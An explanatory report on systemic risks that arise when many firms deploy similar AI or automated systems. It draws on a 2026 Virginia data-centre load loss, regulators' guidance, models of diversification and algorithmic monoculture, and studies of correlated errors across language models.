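# Risks that only become visible across a whole sector, and why individual firms may miss them when deploying AI

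## What single-firm checks cover and what they leave out

A sector-wide risk depends on how several firms' systems behave together, so no single firm can measure its size from its own tests or data. For example, on the morning of 22 July 2026, a high-voltage power line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres in the area switched to their own backup power. Each kept its computers running as its owner intended, but together they took almost 4,000 MW of demand off the grid within minutes. It was the largest loss of this kind that PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, had experienced.

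Ordinary protection devices switched over when the voltage left the range that the owners had set, and no AI model made any of those decisions. The event is relevant to AI because of its structure. Each firm's equipment worked, but the combined response across many firms caused the trouble. Only evidence about AI can settle whether AI models at different firms would also act alike.

### What a firm checks

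Firms in energy and finance now use AI for work such as forecasting demand, setting prices and informing trades. They check it through single-firm assurance, meaning the testing, monitoring, audit and documentation that one organisation uses to show that its own AI system works as intended. The field has no agreed definition of assurance yet. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, gave a working definition in *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input issued in June. *AI assurance* defines the term as measuring and evaluating whether an AI system meets the criteria that apply to it, such as regulations, standards and the organisation's own values, and communicating the result.

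Ofgem divides the work into five stages. The table shows each stage for a hypothetical electricity supplier that uses an AI model to forecast its customers' power demand for the next day.

| Stage | What the firm does | What it wants to know about the forecasting model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Defines objectives, risks, governance and intended outcomes | What is the forecast for, how wrong may it be, and who answers for it? |
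| Testing | Checks performance, robustness, safety and fairness before use | How large are the errors on days the model has never seen, such as a sudden cold spell? |
| Deployment | Puts the model into live operation with suitable controls | Does it work with the real data feeds, and can staff override it? |
| Monitoring | Tracks performance, risks and outcomes in use | Is it still as accurate as it was in testing? |
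| Review | Evaluates the system and its governance at intervals | Should the firm keep the model, update it or retire it? |

Ofgem's examples of evidence include risk assessments, decision logs, stress tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), third-party audits and incident reports. A small supplier with a low-risk tool would need fewer of these than a network company whose model helps run the grid.

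Finance is moving in the same direction. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for institutions that adopt AI. The practices cover governance across the organisation and the management of different stages of development and deployment. They are aimed mainly at boards and senior managers, who have authority only over their own institutions.

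These checks have limits even for one system in one firm. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), the guidance that the call for input builds on, says that nobody can fully test or completely explain an AI system, because it depends on training data, its tasks are complex and the range of possible inputs is enormous. Ofgem therefore asks firms to also assess what surrounds the model, including the staff who oversee it, conventional safety equipment and the plans for recovery after a failure. This is a much better test than checking the model alone, but it still covers one organisation, and the guidance asks firms to identify and rank AI risks within their own.

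The same Ofgem guidance tells firms to weigh possible harm to the energy system as well as to consumers, and the call for input adds that assurance should consider system-level behaviour and the potential for cascading impacts. This is difficult to do in practice. Suppose twenty suppliers buy the forecasting model in the table, and it underestimates demand on a particular kind of cold evening. Each supplier sees an error within the margin it accepted at the design stage. Independent errors would partly cancel out across the twenty, but these are all underestimates, so the operator that balances the grid has to cover the combined shortfall at once. Every supplier could complete all five stages conscientiously without any of them measuring that shortfall.

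### Four routes from firm to sector

Sector-wide risks arise by four routes:

- A shared part fails. In July 2024 a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike set off a worldwide IT outage that interrupted important banking and payment services.
- Separate systems react alike. Trading models at several firms, built on similar data, all sell when the price drops.
- Systems feed on each other's actions. In Virginia the first data centres to leave the grid pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage drove off a further 1,099 MW.
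- Small harms add up. Fifty lenders each wrongly refuse four good applicants a month, too few for any one lender to notice, and two hundred people go without credit.

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when a shared part, supplier, data source or design fails and brings down several systems together. Systems show correlated behaviour when they do the same thing at the same time more often than chance would produce. This is usually called herding when they all move in one direction. In a feedback loop, systems react to changes that they and others have just caused, which makes the disturbance grow. One event can involve more than one of these patterns. In Virginia, the first wave of disconnections was correlated behaviour and the second was feedback.

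The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), on AI in the financial system, cites the CrowdStrike case, which involved ordinary software. It also describes an AI version of the same failure, in which an outage at a supplier whose model many firms use to serve customers could leave those firms unable to make urgent payments. Even without an outage, many lenders that build on the same open-source component may all misjudge the same borrowers if it contains an unknown bias, while every system appears to run normally.

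How quickly a sector-wide problem develops affects who notices it. In June, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of practitioners that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority convene, observed that an outage could spread within minutes, whereas correlated errors might build up gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record this as the members' analysis, without a documented case, so the gradual build-up of errors is for now supported more by reasoning than by observation.

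Wider use of AI could make firms more alike or less alike. The Bank of England expects that a few widely used models or data sets could push traders into similar positions, but it also says investment managers could use AI to tailor products to each client, which would reduce correlations in the market. Measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger.

### How prices and grids respond

Herding and feedback cause damage through something all the firms share, which in a market is the price. A trader who wants to sell immediately has to accept the best bids available. A large sale uses those up and moves on to lower ones, so selling pushes the price down, and buying pushes it up in the same way. This price impact depends on the volume of orders that arrives at once relative to what the other side of the market can absorb.

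Two episodes in the market for British government bonds, known as gilts, suggest how much timing matters. In autumn 2022 pension funds and insurers sold gilts heavily within a single week, and the market stopped working properly. In spring 2026 hedge funds sold about twice as much over a month, and the market kept functioning. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the pace of the sales. The comparison is slightly less striking than it looks, because the 2022 sales were 80 per cent as large as the later ones when measured by sensitivity to interest rates, and in 2026 other investors were ready to buy. The Bank blames AI for neither episode, but an order has the same effect on prices whether a person or a model places it.

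On a grid, the shared quantities are frequency and voltage. Power stations must produce what customers use from moment to moment, and any imbalance changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 Hz in North America. If a large block of demand vanishes, the frequency rises, usually with the voltage. If a power station fails, the frequency falls. Operators turn generation down or up until it matches demand again. Wharton (2026) reported to PJM's members in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz on 22 July and that operators brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow thirty.

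Firms' systems both use these quantities as inputs and affect them. When one fund's selling lowers a price, the next fund receives the lower price as market data, with no indication of the cause.

### Why a firm may miss the risk

A sector can run into trouble even when each firm in it is well managed. The Bank of England sees this danger especially where firms lack "sufficient information or incentives" to take account of the system as a whole. Firms may not have the data to see sector-wide risks, and the costs of those risks may fall on others. The way firms run their tests is a third obstacle.

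A firm lacks other firms' data, and its own logs may record a success. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, describes the July event from inside a data centre in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary for Power Magazine written in a personal capacity. The switch to backup succeeded, and nothing in the data centre's event log marked it as a problem. Firms also lack information from utilities. Savalia asks utilities to publish how their lines try to reconnect after a fault, because data centres can't adapt their settings to a sequence they don't know. Information is harder to share in trading, where a firm is unlikely to reveal its strategy to learn whether its rivals have the same one.

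A single firm is limited more by what it can measure than by what it is aware of. Data centres in the same part of Virginia had dropped about 1,500 MW twice before, in July 2024 and February 2025, so an attentive operator could have known about the danger by the summer of 2026. But it would have needed its neighbours' settings and loads to work out that the next event would be more than twice as large.

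A firm's tests also hold the rest of the system fixed. A common way to test a trading model is to replay past prices, which do not react to the model's trades. However much the model sells in the test, the next price is the historical one, and the other traders are those who were active then, with the models they had at the time. A data centre that tests its backup by cutting its own supply has the same problem, because its neighbours stay connected and the test hardly affects the grid. More history would help less than one might hope, because days on which most of a sector moves at once are rare. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI models learn from the past and predict rare events poorly.

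Most of the cost of a firm's decision can also fall on others. In Savalia's account, data centre owners set their equipment to switch to battery early because the switch does them no harm, while losing a rack of servers would be disastrous. Power stations had to adjust to the lost demand, and the effects reached well beyond Virginia. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a rapid frequency spike across the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that serves most of the eastern half of the continent. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Cecchetti and colleagues treat externalities as a basic justification for regulation.

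This obstacle would remain even if every firm had perfect data. Staying connected through a disturbance lets it travel further into the facility, and Savalia concedes that the equipment in some existing data centres cannot do this. Savalia counters that the industry eventually suffers when facilities disconnect, because each large event strengthens its political opponents and weakens its case for faster grid connections. That is true for data centres as a group, but a single owner who pays for better equipment bears the whole expense, barely changes the total load that disconnects, and shares the industry's improved reputation with competitors who spent nothing.

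People close to the event do not fully agree on whether the firms were at fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Savalia maintains that no individual setting was wrong and that the failure was one of coordination, though Savalia's employer is itself a large operator of data centres. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the settings are judged by their effect on one building or on the whole region. A setting that sensibly protects one building can be too sensitive for a region full of similar buildings, and someone responsible for the region has to identify that problem.

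### Supervising one firm and supervising the system

Financial regulators distinguish microprudential supervision, which covers the safety and soundness of individual firms, from macroprudential supervision, which covers the whole system, including what firms do collectively in a shock. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks and insurers, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors the financial system as a whole.

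If a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans, its supervisor would want to know whether the bank understands the model, controls its data and has a senior manager who is accountable for it. The Committee would want to know how many other lenders rely on the same components, and whether an error in them could cause losses at several large banks and make credit scarcer across the economy. Even if every bank satisfied its supervisor, the Committee would still not have answers to its questions.

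The Committee has begun to ask such questions about AI that acts with some autonomy. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), it requested further work on these agents in payments and financial markets. For trading, the July Financial Stability Report then separated the issue of whether firms can understand and govern their models from whether regulators have the visibility, indicators and means of intervention to contain the models' collective behaviour. In June, Consortium members had similarly suggested shifting the emphasis from whether each firm can deploy AI safely towards whether the wider system can observe, test and contain its behaviour.

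Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, argue that rules focused on harm to individuals, such as the EU's AI Act, cannot deal with most sources of systemic risk. Yet they expect existing macroprudential tools, such as capital requirements and automatic trading halts, to be broadly sufficient once recalibrated. They worry more about whether supervisors can see what is happening. They examine eleven existing features of AI and link only one, the difficulty of monitoring it, to all five of their sources of systemic risk. They link similar models and a small number of suppliers to four each. These links are expert judgements, and they do not estimate the strength of any of them.

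Firm-level supervision is still needed alongside system-level supervision. The Bank of England calls the operational resilience of individual firms the essential foundation for the resilience of the system, and a regulator who wants to know how many lenders share a component relies on each lender to keep track of the components it uses.

Seeing the whole system is also of limited use without authority over the firms in it. PJM could see the load disappear from its grid, but data centres were not yet subject to the reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets for companies that run the grid. On 16 July, six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for such loads by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect requirements for ride-through (the ability to stay connected during a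 brief disturbance in voltage or frequency) until 2027.

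## Why safe choices by each firm can add up to an unsafe system

Two sectors can contain firms with the same failure rate and still differ enormously in how often many firms fail at once. Take twenty firms that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, so that one firm's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is

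Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 20, ≈ 0.0000014

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k firms out of twenty. That is about once in 730,000 years. Now suppose that all twenty rely on one component, which fails in 1 per cent of years and brings every firm down with it. All twenty then fail together about once a century. Each firm's own test reads 1 per cent in both cases.

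The track record can also mislead, because the more dangerous sector will usually look safer. At least one firm fails in about 18 per cent of years when failures are independent, but in only 1 per cent when the firms share the component. Over twenty years, the sector with the shared component has an 82 per cent chance of no failures, compared with 2 per cent for the other.

Even if the shared component accounts for only a tenth of each firm's risk, all twenty firms still fail together about once in a thousand years. That is roughly 700 times as often as even five of them would fail together if their failures were independent.

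### How far errors cancel out

Many AI systems, such as demand forecasting models, produce errors of varying size instead of failing outright. A short derivation shows how much these errors cancel out across twenty electricity suppliers.

Let N be the number of firms and eᵢ the error of firm i, as a percentage of its customers' demand. Suppose the firms are the same size and their errors average zero over time. Let σ² be the variance of each firm's error (the average of its square), so σ is the typical size of an error. Let ρ be the correlation between two firms' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The sector's combined error, as a percentage of total demand, is the average ē = (e₁ + … + e_N)/N.

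Squaring the sum of the errors produces N terms in which a firm's error multiplies itself, each with an average of σ². It also produces N(N−1) terms in which two different firms' errors multiply each other, each with an average of ρσ². Therefore:

Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N²

= (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as firms join the sector, because it comes from errors specific to each firm. The second term doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many firms there are. The table shows the typical combined error (the square root of the variance) if each supplier's forecast is typically off by 4 per cent.

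| Correlation ρ | 1 firm | 20 firms | 200 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

If the correlation between firms' errors is 0.3, the errors of twenty firms cancel out only about as well as those of three independent firms, and adding another 180 firms barely helps. A sector with many competitors can therefore still have little diversity.

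The formula uses one correlation for every pair of firms. If pairs differ, it uses their average. A more serious limitation is that correlation can change with conditions. Models that err independently on ordinary days may all err in the same direction during a cold spell unlike any in their training data, and a correlation averaged over all days would hide this.

### Why a firm cannot find the correlation in its own data

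To estimate ρ, someone has to multiply two firms' errors from the same day and average the products over many days. A supplier's log records only its own errors. If it shows errors of +3, −2 and +4 per cent on three days, a rival's errors could have been identical or exactly opposite, and the log would be the same. A longer log would improve the supplier's estimate of σ but would not help it estimate ρ.

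Public data can narrow the gap. If the grid operator publishes the total imbalance, a supplier can check whether its own errors tend to occur at the same time. In banking, outsiders can compare share prices. *The two faces of interbank correlation* (Schaeck, Silva Buston and Wagner, 2017) splits the correlation between banks' share returns into a part that comes from diversification and a bank-specific part. Diversification accounted for much of the correlation among American bank holding companies, but the bank-specific part was the one that predicted failures. A high correlation can have a fairly harmless source, so a regulator needs to know why firms move together as well as how closely.

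That work is about banks. The equivalent for AI models is to give several firms' systems the same inputs and compare their outputs, as researchers have begun to do with language models.

### Why banks become too similar

A firm that knew the correlation might still have no reason to reduce it. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each bank safer but also makes banks more likely to fail together.

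In a simple version of Wagner's model, two banks each invest in a different asset. The return on each asset is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the other. Each bank owes its depositors 10 and fails if its asset returns less than that. So each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail.

If two banks that each hold a different asset swap part of their holdings, a bad return on one asset is less likely to bankrupt the bank that originally held it, but the banks' portfolios become more alike.

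| Share held in the other bank's asset | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |

A bank that cares only about its own survival goes to 50 per cent. The two portfolios are then identical, so neither bank ever fails alone. Going from 30 to 50 per cent reduces each bank's own risk of failure by 0.4 percentage points but raises the risk that both fail together by 0.6 points.

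Whether this is bad for society depends on how much a joint failure costs. When one bank fails, healthy banks can take over its customers, but nobody can do that if they have all failed. If a joint failure costs more than two separate failures, the banks should stop short of 50 per cent. However, diversifying fully is worse than not diversifying at all only if a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single failure. Wagner's result is therefore a good argument against making banks identical, but a much weaker one against diversification in general.

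A regulator who wants banks to differ has to accept that each bank may be less safe. *Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* (2021) shows this by extending the model to short positions, which are bets that an asset will fall. If each bank bets against the other's asset, the chance that both fail drops, from 1 to 0.7 per cent when the bets are worth half of each bank's funds. But each bank's own chance of failing rises from 10 to 23 per cent, under the same assumptions as in the table. A supervisor who looked at the banks one by one would therefore object to these bets, even though they make a joint failure less likely.

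Neither paper is about AI, but the reasoning applies to AI if firms can reduce their own errors by adopting the model or data that others use, and if the harm grows faster than the number of firms that fail.

### How a more accurate model can give a worse result

Wagner's banks get into trouble when returns are bad. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a model can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. The paper uses the example of hiring to study monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

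In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates independently or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it.

Suppose only one of three candidates is good. Kleinberg and Raghavan use several models of ranking errors, including the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a factor of φ for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A higher φ therefore means greater accuracy. If φ is 1.75 for the private rankings and 1.9 for the vendor's, a private ranking puts the good candidate first 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for the vendor's. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

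| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks privately | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| This firm uses the vendor | 44.6% | 42.3% |

Each firm does better with the vendor, whatever the other firm does, so both use it and each has a 42.3 per cent chance of hiring the good candidate. If both had kept their private rankings, each would have had a 42.6 per cent chance. The chance that either of them hires the good candidate falls from 85.3 to 84.6 per cent, although both firms have switched to a more accurate ranking.

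This happens because private rankings give the good candidate a second, independent look. If the first firm misses this candidate, a second firm with its own ranking catches the mistake 69 per cent of the time. A second firm that shares the first firm's ranking has to work down the same flawed list, and succeeds only 66 per cent of the time. The joint chance is highest in this example, at 86.3 per cent, when one firm uses the vendor and the other ranks privately. But the firm that ranks privately would improve its own result by switching to the vendor.

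The loss is small and occurs only in a narrow range, when the vendor's φ is between about 1.85 and 1.96. The firms won't both choose the vendor if its φ is lower, and if it is higher, the vendor is accurate enough that sharing its ranking gives the better joint result.

The general theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, however accurate the firms' private rankings are, there is some more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

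The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other models of error don't. In one standard alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also suggest modest losses. In one, the total quality of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct cases in which a positive total becomes negative, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in similar hiring markets and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

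Still, the theorem shows that a sector does not necessarily improve when every firm in it adopts a more accurate model, though firms and regulators might naturally assume that it does. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that people might not notice such a loss, because no shock draws attention to it. The theorem applies to both AI models and simpler algorithms, but the accuracy levels in these examples are not measurements of real systems.

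### How selling can feed on itself

In the hiring example, each firm affects the other only by hiring a candidate. In a market, firms also move the shared price, so a rule they share for controlling risk can set off a feedback loop.

Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same shares. Each fund limits its holding multiplied by daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change, to £10 million. Volatility starts at 1 per cent, so each fund is at its limit. After each day, the funds update their estimate of variance, which is volatility squared, to 90 per cent of the old variance plus 10 per cent of the square of the latest price change. Suppose also that every £1 billion of sales in a day lowers the price by 1 per cent.

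1. Bad news lowers the price by 3 per cent. The estimate of volatility rises, which lowers the limit on each fund's holding.
2. All ten funds sell to get back under the limit. Together they sell £2.2 billion, and the price falls again.
3. The models treat this second fall as fresh evidence of volatility, so the limit drops further and the funds sell more.
4. The next fall is small. The volatility estimate starts to come down, and the selling stops.

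| Day | Price change | New volatility estimate | New limit per fund | Sales per fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% (news) | 1.34% | £745m | £225m |
| 2 | −2.2% (sales) | 1.46% | £686m | £43m |
| 3 | −0.4% (sales) | 1.39% | £720m | None |

The price ends up 5.6 per cent lower, although the news alone lowered it by only 3 per cent. If only one fund had used the rule, its sales would have pushed the price down by another 0.2 per cent and the loop would have ended there. A fund that tested its rule alone would find roughly the same small effect. Its limit worked as intended, reducing the fund's exposure when the market became riskier.

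How much the funds' own selling lowers the price depends heavily on how easily the market can absorb sales. If each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 2 per cent instead of 1, the total fall is 11.6 per cent, and the part caused by the funds' own selling more than triples, from 2.6 to 8.6 percentage points. In reality, buyers might step in, and funds with different limits wouldn't all sell on the same day. The example leaves both out to isolate the mechanism.

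None of this requires AI. Automated traders were selling into falling markets in 2007 and 2010, long before today's models. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar loop among investors who have borrowed. Falling prices reduce the value of their collateral, and they all rush to sell at once. AI could strengthen the loop by suggesting similar positions to many investors, or speed it up by shortening the time between a price change and the response. Cecchetti and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't estimate how much AI would add.

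### Matching features of AI to sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues start from five ways in which financial systems get into trouble, all of them older than AI:

- **Liquidity mismatches.** Banks owe money that customers can withdraw at once, but have lent it for years.
- **Common exposure.** Many institutions stand to lose from the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- **Interconnectedness.** Losses pass from one institution to another through a web of contracts.
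- **Lack of substitutability.** Few suppliers provide a critical service.
- **Leverage and procyclicality.** Borrowing amplifies booms and busts.

They then judge which features of AI could create or worsen each of these problems. Similar models, for instance, could give institutions the same exposures and the same reactions to a shock. Users who discover that the models don't work may also all withdraw from the same positions at once. They link legal uncertainty about AI only to lack of substitutability, because a court ruling could disable a tool that has few alternatives.

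Difficulty of monitoring comes first because it is linked to all five. Supervisors may not see exposures that run through "clients of clients of clients", and they may discover that a service has no substitute only after it fails. Sudden news about something nobody could observe properly also does more damage to institutions that depend on borrowing or short-term funding.

The ranking only counts links, so a feature with two could be more dangerous than one with four, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge. The report's executive summary nevertheless presents the list "in order of importance". Google's AI tool NotebookLM drafted that summary, and Cecchetti and colleagues edited it. Their shorter version from January 2026 singles out five features without ranking them: concentration among suppliers, similar models, monitoring, excessive trust and speed.

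Similar models raise the correlation between firms, and a dominant supplier resembles the shared component in the twenty-firm example. Poor monitoring does not directly cause either problem, but it still matters because it leaves a supervisor unable to tell whether the correlation in a sector is 0.1 or 0.3, or how many funds have the same selling rule.

The report also describes similarity between models that predates AI. Risk managers were already learning from the same textbooks, and four providers of financial risk management systems already have more than half of that market. The effect of AI should therefore be judged against this existing similarity, which Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to increase, particularly for rare events. If many models underestimate the same rare event, their users may all try to leave the same positions once better information arrives, possibly before the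 event happens.

### The case for monoculture

Much of the concern about monoculture may be exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue this in detail in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan is also an author of the theorem about hiring. They compare monoculture with polyculture, in which different firms use different algorithms, and focus on decisions about people.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the concern that a shared hiring algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. When two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate misses out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If nothing is known about how the algorithms rank people, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out in either case. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because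 there is only one ranking to examine.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that polyculture is as diverse as simple models assume. Human recruiters share biases, and separately built algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so the realistic alternative to a shared model is a set of models whose errors already correlate. Firms are also free to look for better information, so an employer can profit by finding good candidates whom a poor shared algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms can choose their own ranking method, the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

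Their most constructive argument is that a single model can combine the knowledge of many, which they call ensembling. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Polyculture was close behind, and an ordinary shared model was further back. They concede that ensembling may be infeasible in practice, since someone still has to produce the separate estimates.

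They concede more on exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain. If every decision-maker follows the same model and it wrongly rejects a good option, nobody may ever collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. In their simulations, separate groups that didn't share information identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared everything.

### How far the defence applies to markets and grids

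Hedden and Raghavan leave fields with a different structure to future work, and their arguments transfer unevenly to markets and power grids.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs works because a candidate can accept only one of them. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm has to choose someone else, even if both use the same ranking. In the selling loop, one fund's sale makes the others more likely to sell too, because it lowers the price. The second wave of disconnections in Virginia had the same kind of cause. There is no similar limit on how many can disconnect, and the total harm isn't fixed either.

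Lending falls in between. Hedden and Raghavan treat it as similar to hiring because the amount creditors have to lend is roughly fixed. That seems reasonable in normal times, but if a shared model makes pessimistic predictions, lenders can also lend less overall, and then more people go without credit.

Competition helps to some extent in markets, because an investor who buys while everyone else is selling can make a profit. Such buyers help to stop a fall if they have enough money and act in time. Grids offer much less incentive to act differently from others, because a data centre earns hardly anything by staying connected. The limit on losses that Hedden and Raghavan cite comes from models of hiring, so it gives no assurance about markets or grids.

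Ensembling has mixed effects. Suppose the twenty electricity suppliers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, all switch to the average of their forecasts. Each supplier's typical error falls from 4 to 2.3 per cent. The sector's combined error stays at 2.3 per cent, because replacing each forecast with the average leaves their total unchanged. Every supplier benefits and the grid is no worse off, even though the suppliers' errors are now perfectly correlated.

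Wagner's fully diversified banks also pool their assets, but with a different effect. Their combined return is the same as before and each bank is safer, yet the chance that both fail has doubled. This is because a bank fails at a threshold, when it cannot pay its depositors, whereas a forecasting error does harm roughly in proportion to its size. Trading limits and the protection settings of data centres also work by thresholds. If firms with such limits all rely on one pooled estimate, they may cross them less often, but they will tend to cross them together. The pooled model would also be a shared component that could itself fail.

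So the defence is fairly strong for averaged forecasts and for decisions about scarce places. It is weakest where systems act at a threshold and each action makes the next more likely, as often happens in trading and power supply.

### When shared behaviour helps

Firms often benefit from behaving alike. A shared model can be much better than any they could build separately, as when the vendor's φ exceeds 1.96 in the hiring example. A common system can also be easier to inspect and repair, because one correction reaches every user.

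Shared behaviour can also stabilise a system directly. When a power station fails and the frequency drops, a grid needs many devices to respond in the same way by supplying more power or using less. Grid operators also want every data centre in a region to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which is another form of correlated behaviour. In a market, investors who all buy when prices fall too far would have a similar effect. In each case, the response pushes the shared price, frequency or voltage back towards its normal level, whereas the selling funds pushed the price further away.

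The size of the combined response matters as well as its direction. Suppose a grid is short of 1,000 MW and twenty battery operators detect the falling frequency. They close the gap if each adds 50 MW, but if each adds 100 MW, they create a 1,000 MW surplus. Adding power is the right response, but a battery operator can choose the right amount only if it knows how many others will respond or if the grid operator has set its share in advance.

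## Experiments on how alike AI models act

A single firm cannot measure how closely its AI model's errors match those of other firms' models, but researchers can compare many models at once. Most have used large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ran these models in tests and simulations, so the results concern real AI models but not systems that banks, funds or power companies were using.

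### Shared mistakes

Two good models often agree because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative about how alike they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same answer when both were wrong.

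| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers more often than an average pair did, by about 13 percentage points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face.

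Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a different model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would be 75 per cent if all the employers used the same model, and only 0.3 per cent if they ranked applicants independently and at random.

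Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, where each employer had one post to fill, employers made the best hires when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia, for example, are much more likely to say Sydney than Perth. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models questions from ten standard tests, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two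 wrong answers to the same question would match by chance. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs typically scored around 0.14, a modest excess that remained after a much stricter correction.

### When hard questions look like shared habits

Models can also make correlated errors simply because they take the same test and some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones correctly, and on any given question their errors are independent. Each model is wrong half the time overall, but both are wrong on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent if their errors were uncorrelated across the whole test. The correlation between their errors is 0.64.

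Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, the correction can also hide real similarity, because researchers have to infer how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction removes the blind spot from the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether there is a monoculture, but that the more varied Hugging Face models do show some, because those models cluster more by who built them than by what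 they are good at.

A sufficiently flexible statistical model can provably explain away any pattern of agreement among AI models, so a regulator has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement count as a concern.

The cause of a joint failure hardly affects its size, but it does affect the remedy. If twenty electricity suppliers underestimate demand on the same evening, the grid operator faces the same shortfall whether demand was hard to forecast that evening or the suppliers' models shared a flaw. Switching some suppliers to another model could correct a shared flaw, but it would do little if demand that evening was hard to forecast with any available model.

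The same problem affects one of the highest correlations in the literature, reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so part of the 0.77 reflects surprises that all three missed. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

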